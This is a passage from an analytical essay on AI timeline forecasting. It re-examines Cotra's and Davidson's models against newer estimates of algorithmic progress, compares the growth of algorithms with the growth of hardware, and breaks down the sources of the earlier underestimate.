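The measurement may also have flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the scores, and that the sample of code was small. He adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable, mainly through post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models but also noted that loss does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A halving time based on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

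### Davidson's model with newer data

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to the algorithmic parameter. He writes that she and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation nearly correctly but "got killed on algorithmic progress". Much of his evidence comes from John Crox, who in 2025 put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model.

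According to Alexander, the original models had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's data showed 10.7-fold. Crox put the same two quantities at about 2.5 and 12. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also the growth in physical computation that Alexander takes from Epoch.)

Alexander and Crox use nearly the same original algorithmic rate. Alexander uses 1.3, and the default settings in Crox's version, research growth of about 18 percent and an r of 1.25, give between 1.2 and 1.3. Dividing Alexander's total of 3.6 and Crox's total of 2.5 by these rates leaves physical computation growing about 2.8-fold and 2-fold a year, respectively. Crox used the settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which spending on the largest training run grows about 1.9-fold a year and hardware improves very slowly. Alexander's figure includes a fall in the price of computation. Including a fall at Cotra's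 rate would multiply Crox's growth by another 1.3 and close most of the gap. Alexander's 3.6 is therefore closer to what Cotra and Davidson expected in their reports than Crox's 2.5, which reflects the default settings of one simulation.

On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic rate accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall using Alexander's figures and a little over half using Crox's.

Alexander also writes that the model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but Crox made two changes. He first assumed faster growth in computation and algorithms, which moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, so he cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Together, the changes moved the date to late 2028, and his three final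 scenarios averaged about 2030. The measured growth rates therefore account for only about half of the shift, and faster algorithmic progress accounts for only part of that half.

Crox kept r at 1.25, so to get threefold progress he had to assume that research inputs were growing 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). He could instead have kept Davidson's forecast of 25 percent growth in research, which would make r 110/25, or 4.4. Both choices fit the same history, but an r of 4.4 gives much stronger acceleration after AI takes over the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, has since moved a little towards a higher r. He thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, though he would raise r only slightly if AI supplied most of the extra research.

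Alexander also claims that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. This holds only if her ceilings on algorithmic progress rise as well, a condition he does not mention. For the medium horizon, her most heavily weighted anchor, efficiency that triples every year from 2020 reaches the ceiling in 2026. Under Epoch's projection of future training runs, the faster rate therefore moves that anchor's date only from 2038 to 2037. Without the ceiling, the date would be 2031.

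### The half-to-equal ratio with modern numbers

If algorithms improve threefold a year and the computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, the ratio of algorithmic to computational gains is ln 3 / ln 3.6, or 0.86. This is within Grace's range of 0.5 to 1 and agrees with the conclusion of *Algorithmic progress in language models* that growth in computation had contributed more than algorithms had.

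But Grace compared algorithms with faster and cheaper machines, and left growth in spending out of her hardware measure. Most of the 3.6-fold growth comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Computation per dollar has grown by only about 30 percent a year, which makes the ratio of algorithmic to hardware progress ln 3 / ln 1.3, or 4.2.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Ratio to growth in training computation (3.6-fold) | Ratio to growth in computation per dollar (1.3-fold) |
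|---|---|---|
| 1.3, core learning algorithms only | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2.23, extrapolated by Gundlach and colleagues | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 3, the 2024 estimate | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 6, the main 2025 estimate | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| 10, Epoch AI's best guess | 1.8 | 8.8 |

The last column is the one to compare with the 2013 survey. If computation per dollar grew by 60 percent a year, near the top of recent estimates, the column's values would fall by almost half, but all except the first would still be well above 1. Nanochat provides a separate ratio because its fall in cost is divided between a 100-fold software gain and a sixfold hardware gain. These equal 6.6 and 2.6 doublings, so the ratio of software to hardware doublings is about 2.6.

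Language models have therefore not followed the half-to-equal pattern, and the 0.86 ratio is a coincidence of how fast companies raised their budgets. Spending may also affect the numerator. If the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, some of the measured algorithmic progress exists only because companies paid for larger runs. For very small models, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms could have gained less than hardware, which would bring the ratio back below 1.

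### Where the underestimate came from

The gap between Cotra's typical rate and threefold progress can be split into steps, using continuous growth rates because they add.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Growth rate | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's typical choice | 30 months | 28% | |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 52% | 24 points |
| Later estimate for image recognition | 9 months | 92% | 40 points |
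| Language models, threefold a year | 7.6 months | 110% | 18 points |

Cotra's upward shading explains the first 24 points, or about 30 percent of the gap. The rest was already in the measurement she started from. If the true rate is tenfold a year, the shading explains only about 12 percent of the gap.

The largest step is within image recognition. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found the simple improvements, whereas frontier AI is a hard task with more room to improve. This explanation fits the language-model results better than it fits Hernandez and Brown's own data, in which a harder image-recognition target gave almost the same halving time, 17 months. Differences in method and period may also explain much of the 40 points.

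Better evidence was available in 2020. Hernandez and Brown's result for machine translation implies an efficiency gain of 3.9 times a year, well within the range of later estimates for language models. A forecaster who averaged this growth rate with the one from their image-recognition result would have started from a halving time of about nine months.

Classical problems could have affected Cotra's rates only through the shading, so they account for at most 30 percent of the gap and probably less. The fastest progress recorded for them, a halving time of 13 months for integer programming, would have raised her starting rate if she had used it by itself. But a newer comparison, summarised in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that integer programming solvers became only about 50 times as fast between roughly 2001 and 2020. That is a factor of about 1.2 a year, close to the rates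 she chose. Classical problems also have no counterpart to training data, so even a perfect survey of solvers and chess programs would have missed the larger source of efficiency in Patel and Han's experiments.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a recent acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including integer programming, the chess program Stockfish and matrix multiplication. As of August 2026, none showed a clear change of pace. Two of them, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, are neural-network training tasks, and AI systems had contributed to both records. Like classical problems, machine learning can therefore show steady progress when the task stays small and fixed, as with matching AlexNet's accuracy in the measurement Cotra used.
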